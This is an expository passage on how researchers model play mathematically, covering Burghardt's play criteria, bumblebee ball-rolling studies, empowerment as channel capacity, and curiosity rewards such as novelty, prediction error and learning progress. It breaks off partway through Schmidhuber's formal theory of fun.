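# Empowerment and curiosity as formal models of play

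## What play is and how researchers have tried to put it in a formula

Play is voluntary activity that people and other animals do for its own sake, repeat with variation, and do not direct at any immediate practical need. A child who builds a tower of blocks, knocks it down and builds another is playing, and so is a dog that shakes a slipper it won't eat. Biologists and psychologists have studied play since the nineteenth century. More recently, engineers in reinforcement learning and developmental robotics have tried to model it mathematically. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and developmental robotics designs robots whose learning is modelled on that of infants. These engineers usually choose a quantity, such as how much control a robot has over its surroundings or how fast it is learning, and program the robot to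 maximise it.

Putting play in a formula seems odd, because a robot's designer has to write down an objective and play seems to aim at nothing beyond itself. In *Modeling Play in Early Infant Development*, Shaw, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked whether robots could play and develop as children do. They defined play as an infant's spontaneous exploration of objects, actions and places when no bodily need or goal set by others is behind it. This definition makes play a form of exploration, which is activity that reveals what the world contains or how it works. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether play and exploration are the same.

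### How to recognise play

For a long time, observers recognised play mostly by intuition. In *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, Burghardt (2010) complained that older definitions were vague, relied on human emotions, and fitted only some kinds of play. Burghardt, who came to the problem by studying reptiles, proposed five criteria, each of which a behaviour must meet in at least one respect to count as play. In *The (Neuro)science Behind Play*, the neuroscientist Pellis illustrates the criteria with a small child and a spoon.

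1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the setting where it occurs, so that some part of it does nothing for current survival. A child who is eating brings the spoon to the mouth, while a child who is playing may send it past the right ear.
2. The animal does it voluntarily, spontaneously, for pleasure or for its own sake. Lifting and flinging the spoon is the reward, and no food has to arrive.
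3. It differs in form or timing from the serious version, for instance by being incomplete, exaggerated or awkward. The playing child can move the spoon any way at all, because it need not end up anywhere in particular.
4. The animal repeats it, but not rigidly. The spoon goes past the ear again and again, at different speeds and along different paths.
5. The animal starts when it is fed, healthy and free of serious stress. Hunger or a frightening noise ends the spoon game, whereas a hungry child will go on eating through the noise.

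Burghardt deliberately left fun out of the one-sentence summary of these criteria because it is hard to tell whether an animal such as a turtle is having fun. This lets biologists look for play in species that seem unlikely to play. A Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington shook shoes and boxes as a dog would and played tug-of-war with its keeper. Octopuses have bounced floating balls with jets of water.

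The most careful test of this sort used bumblebees. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) connected a hive to an arena where a clear path led to sugar solution and pollen. Loose wooden balls lay on one side of the path and fixed balls on the other. Over 18 days, 45 bees rolled balls 910 times in total, and one bee did so 117 times, although the balls never yielded food and no bee had to touch one to eat. The bees did not probe the balls as they would a flower, and the males did not try to mate with them. Rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds, and the bees did not get faster with practice, although they do get faster at handling flowers. Rolling increased over several days before it declined. Exploration for food should have fallen off soon after the first inspection, so this pattern looks more like play.

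Galpayage Dona and colleagues tested whether rolling balls was rewarding in itself by letting 42 other bees pass through two coloured chambers, only one of which held balls. When the bees later chose between the empty chambers, they tended to choose the colour where the balls had been. This evidence is modest because each bee chose only once and the bees preferred yellow regardless of which colour had held the balls. But it agrees with the first experiment, in which bees that had rolled a ball returned to the loose balls about 33 times each on average and to the fixed ones about 21 times.

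The criteria are broad. Burghardt counts doodling, gourmet cooking and an infant's first attempts at walking as play. Trying to walk is plainly useful to the infant, so an activity can meet the criteria and still build an ability. The fifth criterion also has a practical use. Because stress suppresses play, researchers who study captive animals often treat the amount of play as a sign of welfare, as *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* explains.

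Biologists sort animal play into three kinds, which often occur together. Physical or locomotor play is running, leaping and swinging without needing to get anywhere. Object play is handling things, for example by carrying, dropping or biting them. Social play is mainly chasing and wrestling; young rats, for example, compete to nuzzle the nape of each other's neck. Two dogs that race for a stick and then fight over it are doing all three. Researchers who study human play add pretend play, such as using a block as a telephone, as well as games with rules, construction and play with language. Burghardt thinks rudimentary versions of these exist in other species. Because play varies so much, a model that fits a baby playing with a rattle may explain little about hide-and-seek. Most of the robot models began with simple object play like the baby's.

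### The vocabulary of the models

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent. At each step the agent is in some state, which is its situation as the model describes it, and takes an action, which may change the state. It then receives a reward, a number that scores how things are going. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward it can expect over the future, even if that means giving up some reward now.

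For a robot arm with a box of blocks, the state might list the position of every block and of the gripper, the actions might be small movements of the arm, and the designer might set a reward of one point whenever three blocks stand in a column. The state description is the list of features a model uses to distinguish situations. It matters because it limits which rewards are possible. If colour is not on the list, a red tower and a blue tower are the same state, so any reward that depends only on the state must be the same for both.

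A point for stacking three blocks is an extrinsic reward, because it marks success at a task that somebody assigned. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience, such as surprise or control. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, borrow an example from psychology: a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting has an intrinsic motive, and a classmate who does it for the grade has an extrinsic one. They class hunger as extrinsic, even though it arises inside the body, because food satisfies it.

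Barto (2012) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that an animal or robot can generate its own rewards, although standard diagrams of reinforcement learning are often misread as ruling this out because they place the source of reward in the environment. The "agent" in these diagrams is only the component that learns from reward, and its "environment" includes the rest of the animal's nervous system or the robot's software. Those other parts can issue a reward for surprise, and the same learning procedure still works. Psychologists had already observed behaviour that called for an explanation of this kind. Rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without a food reward, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach places they had not seen.

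Many intrinsic rewards come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Its basic quantity, entropy, measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Flipping a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, because it always lands heads. Flipping a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a friend looks at the fair coin and always correctly reports how it fell, the report carries one bit of information about the coin. It carries about 0.53 bits if the friend is wrong one time in ten, and none if the friend guesses without looking. Mutual information can also measure an agent's influence when the agent's action replaces the coin and the state that follows replaces the report. A working light switch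 gives the agent one bit of influence over the room, while a disconnected switch gives it none, however often the agent flips it.

Four quantities recur in models of play. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow them. Novelty is how rarely the agent has encountered a state or event. Information gain is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the world. Learning progress is how fast the agent's predictions or skills in an activity are improving.

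The last of these is an attractive model of a curious child. A system of the kind that *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes rewards itself in proportion to the fall in its prediction errors, so it tends to pass over both what it already predicts well and what it cannot learn to predict. Empowerment, by contrast, is the main example of an option-counting measure, which scores a situation by how many distinct futures the agent can bring about from it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is, even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew keeps a possibility open. Salge and colleagues say they did not design empowerment to make an agent explore, and they regard it as a complement to curiosity. If an agent has plenty of options but knows little about its surroundings, empowerment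 does not reward it for learning more about them.

### Function, motive and value

Arguments about these quantities easily go wrong because "why do children play?" can mean several things. The function of play is what it does for the player's later life. The motive is what the player wants while playing. The value is what makes play worth having.

A psychologist may claim that stacking blocks teaches the child in our example how weight and balance work. This could be entirely correct about the function of stacking, and children who stack a lot may get better at judging which towers will fall, but it could still be wrong about the child's motive. Perhaps she only wants a tower taller than the cat, and loses interest when the cat walks off, even though she has plenty left to learn about balance. The claim also doesn't settle the value of stacking, since a parent might think the afternoon well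 spent even if the child had learned nothing. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat the motive as a full explanation. "She does it because it's fun" may be true of the motive, but it does not explain how children came to find stacking fun.

Biologists commonly separate the function of a behavior from its mechanism. Galpayage Dona and colleagues distinguish the ultimate functions of play, such as better motor skills, from its proximate mechanism, a pleasant state in the animal. Barto makes a similar point about early research on curiosity. Psychologists accepted that exploration helps an animal survive, but disagreed over whether animals find it rewarding from the start or only because it has led to food and safety before.

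The function of play is harder to establish. *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* points out that play uses energy and can lead to injury, so natural selection should favour it only if its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Burghardt doubts that all play has the same benefit. Some play may grow out of boredom or spare energy and have no lasting effect, some may keep a body or mind in condition, and some may be crucial for reaching a stage of development. Nobody yet knows which kinds of play belong in which group. If Burghardt is right, a formula for the function of play could be correct for an infant learning to walk but not apply to a bored animal in a cage.

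### Why the formulas are in dispute

The objection to option counting is that options are valuable for what one may later do with them. If play is good in itself, a measure that counts options should miss its value. A child's game is no worse when she builds one last tower on the evening before the family gives the blocks away, even though she has hardly any future block-stacking to prepare for.

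Robots driven only by an intrinsic reward seem to be a counterexample, because they produce varied behaviour without a task. Ralf Der and Georg Martius called their book about one family of them *The Playful Machine*. If maximising a number produces behaviour that an observer would call play, the number may capture what play is. A critic can answer that the robot is only maximising a number and merely looks playful. But the same might be true of a child, whose brain may compute something similar without the child knowing it.

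A recent experiment weakens the inference from the robots. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen copies of an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task and received no reward, intrinsic or otherwise, though a text file described them as curious and easily bored. They stacked towers, bowled the rock at cubes arranged as pins, and drew new figures on the ground hour after hour. One challenged itself to hop round a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. Cloos and colleagues matched this behaviour to marks of play described by Burghardt, the historian Johan Huizinga and the philosopher Bernard Suits, who held that a game requires obstacles the player accepts voluntarily.

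The time on the island also helped the agents with a later task. When Cloos and colleagues gave them an hour to carry objects to the highest point, they got 10.3 objects there on average, against 3.5 for agents new to the island. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest tower.

Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing about games, so these agents are poor evidence about what motivates a child. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, since the agents discovered facts about an island they had never seen. Even if memorised examples do explain it, the agents behaved in ways that looked like play without any engineered reward for control, novelty or learning. So if a reward can produce such behaviour in a robot, that is only weak evidence that play consists in pursuing that reward.

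Researchers have drawn four conclusions about what the formulas capture. The first is that play is the pursuit of control and options, which something like empowerment describes. The second is that players pursue learning, and their enjoyment depends on novelty, information gain or learning progress. The third is that playing means setting and pursuing one's own goals, as autotelic agents do. These are artificial agents that generate their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. The fourth is that all these measures describe exploration rather than play, because players willingly take on unnecessary obstacles, extra effort and rules when they could reach the same end more easily without them.

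## First view: play is the pursuit of control and options

A baby who discovers that shaking a rattle makes a noise will usually shake it again. Karl Groos, a German philosopher who wrote two books on play at the end of the nineteenth century, thought the baby enjoys being the cause of the noise. His *The Play of Man* (1901) begins with playful experimentation. In *The Play of Animals*, Groos argued that players get more satisfaction from overcoming greater difficulties, whether they are coordinating their muscles or solving a chess problem. He linked this joy in conquest to success in the struggle for existence, so he thought it was a mistake to call play aimless.

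According to *competence motivation*, Clark Hull's theory dominated research on motivation in the late 1930s and the 1940s. It did not easily account for such a pleasure, because it treated every motive as an attempt to reduce an uncomfortable state such as hunger or thirst. Theories of this kind could not explain why animals and people play and explore without external rewards, according to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019). In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) proposed that people also have a basic motive, which he called effectance motivation, to affect their surroundings and become competent at dealing with them.

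Neither Groos nor White gave a way to measure control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed one in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They developed it to explain how an animal can choose well when evolution provides little feedback except death, rather than to explain play. They argued that very different things are worth having because they all give an agent more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move and reproduce, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Players of the board game Othello similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

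### Empowerment as channel capacity

Counting an agent's possible actions would be a crude measure of control, because many actions may have the same result and one action may have a different result each time. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent's action is the message sent, and the state that follows is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the action could carry about the resulting state. For an agent in state s,

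E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, p(a) gives the probability with which the agent chooses each action, and I is mutual information. The mutual information is the difference between two entropies:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the agent's action is known. A situation therefore scores well if many outcomes are possible and the agent's action determines which one occurs. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment, unlike novelty, does not depend on where the agent has already been.

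Empowerment uses the maximum because mutual information varies with the agent's habits. Somebody who leaves a working light switch up nine times in ten sends only about 0.47 bits through it, and somebody who never touches it sends none. Choosing up and down equally often sends one bit, the most the switch allows, so the empowerment is one bit for all of these people. The probabilities that give the maximum are used only to score the state, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses, and do not predict what the person will do.

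If each action has only one possible outcome, the second entropy is zero, and only the variety of outcomes matters. Variety is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by picking one action for each state and choosing among those actions with equal probability. The entropy of N equally likely states is log₂ N, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

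Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose the light switch does the opposite of what it should one time in ten. Both states of the lamp are still reachable, but empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, the same as for the friend who misreports one coin flip in ten. If the switch has no effect and the lamp comes on at random, the lamp's state varies just as much, but empowerment is zero. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent can bring about. For the switch that fails one time in ten, this number is about 1.4.

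Other players can also be a source of noise. In the simulations in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, agents that maximised their empowerment avoided agents whose behaviour they couldn't predict. This is awkward for a theory of social play, because a fully predictable wrestling partner would be dull. But maximising empowerment can also bring agents together. Salge and colleagues describe simulated agents that could sense only how crowded each direction was. These agents formed groups, because empty space gave them nothing to change, but left each other enough room to move.

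### Counting options on a grid

The standard example is an agent on a floor of square tiles. At each step it can move one tile north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. Every move succeeds unless something blocks it, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

In the open, one step gives five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves and leave three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. Over two steps there are 25 action sequences, but many end on the same tile. For example, north then east leads to the same place as east then north. An agent in the open can end on 13 different tiles, and an agent in the corner can end on six.

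If there is a ball on the tile east of the agent, the agent can roll it one tile ahead by walking into it. The state now includes the ball's position as well as the agent's. One step still gives five outcomes, but two steps give 16, three more than the original 13. The agent can go east and come back, which returns it to its starting tile with the ball moved. It can also reach the north-east and south-east tiles either with or without moving the ball, which adds one outcome for each tile. A fixed block in the ball's place would reduce the original 13 outcomes to 11.

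| Where the agent stands | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits | 13 outcomes, 3.70 bits |
| In a corner | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 6 outcomes, 2.58 bits |
| Beside a fixed block | 4 outcomes, 2.00 bits | 11 outcomes, 3.46 bits |
| Beside a ball | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits | 16 outcomes, 4.00 bits |

The advantage of having a toy grows as the agent looks further ahead. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated the five-step case with a box instead of a ball. An agent far from the box scored 5.93 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 61 tiles it could reach. Near a pushable box, its score rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 outcomes, while an immovable box lowered it slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst. The bumblebees returned more often to loose balls than to fixed ones, as this would suggest, but other explanations fit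 just as well.

The result depends on what the agent can perceive. When Klyubin and colleagues removed the position of the movable box from the agent's senses, the box no longer affected the score. But if the state description included every action the agent had ever taken, every sequence of actions would count as a separate outcome and all places would score the same. All places also score the same if the agent looks too far ahead. In a maze of 100 tiles, an agent with 100 steps can get anywhere from anywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who know and can do everything have no reason to prefer one situation to another. In a model of play, the designer therefore has to choose a suitable horizon and list of features before the ball becomes interesting.

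### Having options and gaining them

An agent can have high empowerment without playing. Salge and colleagues explain that an agent driven by empowerment works out how it could affect the world but need not do any of it. A child standing beside a ball in an open yard has plenty of options, and she doesn't need to kick the ball to keep them. If she kicks it and runs after it, she ends up with about as many options as before. A caretaker with a full ring of keys also has many options, but we would not say that he is playing.

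Gaining empowerment looks more like play. The child can leave the corner and go to the ball. She can also rearrange things, such as by dragging a box to a wall she wants to climb. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) applies the measure to agents that alter their surroundings, on the assumption that organisms act to improve or maintain their empowerment. But perhaps the most promising way for her to gain empowerment is to learn what she can do with the things she already has.

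A child is given a toy with four buttons that make four different sounds. Before she has pressed any, each button might make any of the sounds as far as she knows, so by her own estimate her choice of button carries no information about the sound. Once she has learned them all, her choice carries two bits. The toy hasn't changed, but she can now use it to make the sound she wants. Salge and colleagues account for this by distinguishing an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which depends on its model of the world.

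While the child's estimate is rising from zero to two bits, she presses the buttons repeatedly in different orders. This is voluntary and varied, and it meets no immediate need. If play is ever the pursuit of control, it probably is here. This view also explains why children tire of a toy they have mastered, but it explains less well why a child who knows what every button does keeps pressing the one that quacks.

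In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) say they think that building a better model of causes and effects is by far the most effective way for an agent to gain empowerment. They point out that reinforcement learning researchers have mostly ignored this route. Researchers usually treat empowerment as a feature of places, so an agent gains it by going somewhere better. Their reinforcement learning models do not usually count causal knowledge as part of the agent's state.

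### Why empowerment is hard to estimate

On a small grid, a computer can try every sequence of actions. If actions have noisy outcomes, it must also find the best probabilities for choosing among them, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with all actions equally likely. It then measures how clearly the outcomes of each action differ from the average outcome, makes the more distinctive actions more likely, and repeats these two steps until the score settles.

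The number of sequences soon becomes unmanageable. Five actions give 25 sequences of two steps and 9,765,625 sequences of ten. One shortcut is to keep only the short sequences that contribute most to the score and extend those. This makes longer horizons feasible, but it may discard a sequence that would have led somewhere useful later.

Robots pose a further difficulty because they can move by any amount. Without noise, the exact position of an arm could carry unlimited information in its decimal places, and empowerment would be infinite. The designer therefore has to assume some noise, and the empowerment score depends on how much. Dividing the range of movement into intervals doesn't fully solve the problem. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the model rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent appears to have more options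 at 1.5 than at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

Researchers therefore approximate the score. Jung and colleagues had the agent learn a model of its surroundings from experience, then estimated the score by sampling many random outcomes from the model for each sequence of actions. This was too slow for a robot to do while moving. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a faster method, which treats the effects of small actions as proportional to the actions and assumes noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The problem then splits into separate channels, and a standard formula divides a limited amount of effort among them. The designer also chooses which parts of the future state count when measuring the agent's control.

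Another approach uses two neural networks, one that chooses actions and one that predicts each action from its outcome. The accuracy of these predictions gives a lower bound on the mutual information between actions and outcomes. These methods are useful because exact channel capacity is "notoriously expensive to compute", according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021). But if the second network predicts badly, the method underestimates the agent's empowerment.

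To estimate what it could do, an agent also needs some knowledge of what its actions would cause. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combines empowerment with a reward for information gain, because gaining information improves the model the agent uses to calculate its empowerment. A newborn baby has hardly any such model, so the pursuit of control can't easily explain how a baby's play begins unless something else first gets the baby to try things out.

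### Gopnik on control and causes

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks the two pursuits are much closer than this division suggests. In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024), she argues that learning about causes and gaining empowerment imply each other.

The argument starts from the interventionist account of causation, common in philosophy and statistics, on which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. A falling barometer predicts rain but does not cause it, because forcing the needle down would not change the weather. Empowerment also depends on what happens when an agent changes something. Gopnik infers that an accurate causal model must increase an agent's empowerment, because the agent knows how to bring about more things. Conversely, an agent seeking control will look for cases where varying its actions reliably varies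 the results. These are causal relations, so the agent will learn about causes even if understanding is not its goal.

Gopnik gives the example of a child who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever it touches. The child learns something about objects and also gains a way to reach a distant toy. Engineers can even create causal relations that did not exist before, such as the one between pressing a pedal and the speed of a car.

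This could explain why babies like rattles and busy boxes, which do different things in response to different actions. Gopnik also cites experiments in which babies could move a mobile by kicking or by turning their heads. They went on doing so even when they barely glanced at the mobile, and they smiled when their actions controlled it but not when it moved by itself. Yiu and colleagues compare a dimmer dial, a light switch and a dial that sets the brightness at random. The dimmer is the most empowering because it gives fine control, and the random dial is worse than the switch despite its greater variety. (When Yiu and colleagues asked children and adults which of several machines they would keep to play with, however, their choices shifted towards one that worked at random.)

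The word "imply" is too strong, because causal knowledge and empowerment can increase separately. A child who believes that the button at a pedestrian crossing controls the lights may find out that it is disconnected. Her model of causes has improved, but she now thinks she has less control. A person can also learn that the moon causes the tides without gaining power over either. Gopnik says that this causal claim is about what would happen if we could move the moon, whereas empowerment measures only what the agent can do. Conversely, a prisoner whose cell door swings open gains many options without necessarily learning anything about how doors work.

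Researchers have not settled the mathematics either. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that neither formal tradition fully captures the connection, and they call for a bridge between the two. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) says it is unclear how empowerment relates in theory to rewards for improving a model of the world. Even so, the argument works well for a baby with a rattle, because the baby does not yet know what its actions do and can use almost anything it finds out.

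### Tools and object empowerment

Polani's group at the University of Hertfordshire has applied the idea to tools. *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, by Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, defines object empowerment as an agent's influence over one particular object. It is calculated as before, but counts only that object's states as outcomes. In the paper's simulation, a robot on a grid of 100 tiles had to get a can into a waste bin. It could push the can with its body or fetch a picker, which grips the can and lets the robot swing it round.

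Over six steps, the robot's influence on the can averaged 0.6 bits without the picker and 1.4 bits with it. The score was highest next to the picker, at 4.3 bits, compared with 3.6 bits next to the can. Rewarding this influence therefore encourages the robot to fetch the picker first. When Rasheed and colleagues added it to the reward for finishing the task, the robot needed about 28,800 attempts to learn the best solution, compared with 37,400 without it. With ordinary empowerment, which counts the states of everything, the robot needed 31,000.

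In a second experiment, the robot started with either the picker or a broom, which could push the can but not hold it. Over three steps, the picker gave the robot 0.52 bits of influence on the can and the broom gave it 0.28, barely more than the 0.23 it had with no tool. With the added reward, the robot learned in about 11,700 attempts with the picker and 37,700 with the broom. Ordinary empowerment, calculated one step ahead, was the same for both tools because the robot could move them to the same places.

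These results support the idea that seeking control prepares an agent for later tasks, but they come from small worlds without noise, and the researchers decided in advance that the can was the object that mattered. Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that gives great control over an object may still be useless for a particular task. The robot also had an assigned goal throughout, so we can learn about a possible function of play from the experiment, but not why an animal with no task plays.

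### From evolution to fun

In their behavioural empowerment hypothesis, Salge and colleagues propose that evolution has shaped animals to act, when they have no particular goal, as though they were trying to get as much empowerment as possible. Burghardt observed that animals play under similar conditions, when they are fed, healthy and free of serious stress. The reasoning is that evolution cannot prepare an animal for every situation, but it can give the animal a general preference for situations in which it could do many things. An animal with more options will be better prepared for trouble or opportunity.

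In the strong form of the hypothesis, animals calculate empowerment and maximise it. In the weak form, they only act as if they did, perhaps by following simpler rules that usually have the same effect. Salge and colleagues propose only the weak form for living things, which is sensible because empowerment is hard to calculate. The weak form also doesn't specify a motive, so a young monkey that leaps between branches for pleasure fits it if the leaping keeps the monkey's options open.

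Simulations give the hypothesis some support. An agent that maximises empowerment will balance a pole, since it can do more with an upright pole than with a fallen one. Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi that could move around a small grid and pick up and drop off a passenger. Calculated three steps ahead, the taxi's empowerment was higher near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, near the destination. A taxi driver needs to visit these places, but the simulated taxi had no assigned task. Salge and colleagues rightly do not regard such results as conclusive, since empowerment could produce sensible behaviour in simulations without being the reason animals behave sensibly.

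Jacob Cannell goes much further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the safety of advanced AI. He argues that human drives for power, knowledge, status, curiosity "and even fun" all derive from empowerment. A child can't plan for reproduction decades ahead, but health, knowledge and influence will help with almost anything the child may later want. Curiosity follows because an agent that can't yet predict the effects of its actions has to learn about its body and surroundings before it can control them. Cannell regards video games as exaggerated sources of empowerment that attract us the way very sweet food does. Many games do provide new tools, powers and places to go faster than ordinary life can.

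Cannell also describes a loophole in the original definition, which treats empowerment as an agent's influence over what it senses. A mirror gives an agent a lot of this influence, because every movement produces a matching change in the image. In a text world, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would do nearly as well. Cannell proposes measuring influence over the state of the world instead, but notes that people find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual reality. A child making faces in a mirror is surely playing, so the original definition may describe this game better than Cannell's.

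Cannell's thesis that fun "derives" from empowerment can be read in two ways. It could be a claim about the function of play, that evolution made fun rewarding because it tended to leave animals with more options. Children may then want fun for itself. The thesis is much harder to believe as a claim about motive, that children seek fun in order to get more options. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes raised this point, and Cannell answered that he meant the first reading. But a theory about function still has to explain what makes an activity fun in the moment. For this, Cannell's essay cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who traced fun to improvement in learning.

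## Second view: play is the pursuit of learning

Infants soon tire of things they understand well, but they also tire of things they can't understand at all. Schmidhuber (2010) argues in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that they look for things they don't yet understand but can easily learn. On this view, an activity is fun while it improves the infant's model of the world. A toy that a child has mastered should therefore bore her, even though she has more control over it than ever. Researchers also tried simpler rewards for curiosity, and the ways these fail help explain why Schmidhuber's theory rewards improvement in the model.

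### From novelty to learning progress

The simplest reward is novelty, which pays an agent for going where it has seldom been. *From Curiosity to Competence* measures the novelty of a state s as

r = −log₂ (N(s) / N)

Here r is the reward, N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in that state, and N is the total number of visits to all states. The agent earns one bit for visiting a state that makes up half of its experience, and 6.64 bits for one that makes up a hundredth.

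Counting works on a small grid, but a robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same image twice. Random network distillation avoids this problem by using two neural networks. The first has fixed random settings and turns each image into a list of numbers, and the second learns to produce the same numbers. The second network does well on the kinds of image it has often been trained on, so a large error means that the image is new. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) tried this method, among others, on a simulated fish.

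Novelty does not depend on whether there is anything to learn. A robot could go on earning it in a corridor of identical empty rooms, as long as the state description gives each room its own position. Prediction error comes closer to learning, because it rewards the agent for being wrong:

r = (s′ − f(s, a))²

Here f(s, a) is the state the agent expects after taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that actually follows. Schmidhuber described an agent with this kind of reward in 1990. He assumed that an agent would improve its predictions by going where they are bad, an assumption he later called optimistic.

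Seeking whatever is hardest to predict fails when the predictions can't improve. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes a robot in a room with a television that shows only "snow", the flickering dots of a channel with no programme. Nothing is harder to predict, so the robot would stare at the screen for hours. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, but it can arise without true randomness. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) points out that a robot might run into a wall repeatedly because it can't predict how it will bounce, even though the laws of mechanics determine the bounce.

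One remedy, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests, is to measure surprise only on the features of the state that the agent's actions affect. A network can learn to pick out these features by comparing the states before and after an action to work out which action the agent took. This excludes the snow, because it flickers whatever the robot does. But it also excludes everything else the robot can watch but not influence, such as the traffic outside a window.

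Information gain keeps the traffic and deals with the noise differently, by rewarding the agent for what an observation teaches it:

r = D_KL( p(θ | D, s′) ‖ p(θ | D) )

Here θ stands for the ways the world might work, and D for everything the agent has observed so far. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the agent's probabilities for θ after the observation are from its probabilities before it. Suppose an agent knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails and thinks both equally likely. The first flip reveals which, so the reward is one bit, and later flips give no reward. If the agent already knows that the coin is fair, it can never predict the next flip, but it learns nothing about the coin from the flip, so the reward is zero.

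The noise problem returns if the agent measures what it learns about the current state of the world instead of the rules. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fair die. Each throw reveals which of six faces is up, so the agent gains 2.58 bits of information however often it has thrown the die. One of the agents in *From Curiosity to Competence* calculated information gain from its estimate of the current state, and it fixated on walls that moved at random. Measuring what the agent learns about the rules avoids this in principle, but the agent has to keep a probability for every rule that might hold, which is rarely practical for a robot.

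Learning progress is a cheaper substitute. The agent only has to check whether its predictions are getting better:

r = e_old − e_new

Here e_old is the agent's average error in an activity some time ago, and e_new is its average error now. Neither a mastered activity nor the snow gives any reward, because the agent's error does not fall in either.

### Three activities compared

Suppose a robot can roll a ball and predict where it will stop, flip a light switch, or watch static on a screen. It has done these things 100 times in total and mastered the switch within ten tries.

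| Activity | Times tried | Prediction error | Novelty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling the ball | 40 | 0.50, falling to 0.30 | 1.32 bits | 0.20 |
| Flipping the switch | 10 | steady at 0.02 | 3.32 bits | 0 |
| Watching the snow | 50 | steady at 0.90 | 1.00 bit | 0 |

If the reward is novelty, the robot goes to the switch, which it has tried least. If the reward is prediction error, it watches the snow. If the reward is learning progress, it goes to the ball. Information gain depends on the robot's beliefs, so it can't be calculated from the table alone, but the steady errors suggest that the robot's beliefs about the switch and the snow have settled, in which case a robot rewarded for information gain would also choose the ball.

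The result for novelty depends on what counts as a state. In the table, watching the snow is one state, which the robot has visited 50 times. If each picture on the screen were a separate state, every picture would be new and the robot would never look away.

Learning progress can also reward a robot that has learned nothing. If the robot compares its error now with its error a moment ago, regardless of what it was doing then, turning from the screen to the switch counts as an improvement from 0.90 to 0.02. The reward is 0.88, more than four times what the ball offers. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that keeps opening and closing its eyes in front of the snow for this reason.

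### Schmidhuber's theory of fun

Schmidhuber avoids the trap by testing the old model and the improved model on the same data, ideally everything that the agent has ever experienced. His agent has a model that learns to predict or compress its experience, and a controller that learns which actions make the model better. In *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (2010), he simply equates the learning progress of the model with the fun of the controller. In its plainest form, the reward is

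fun = C(old model) − C(new model)

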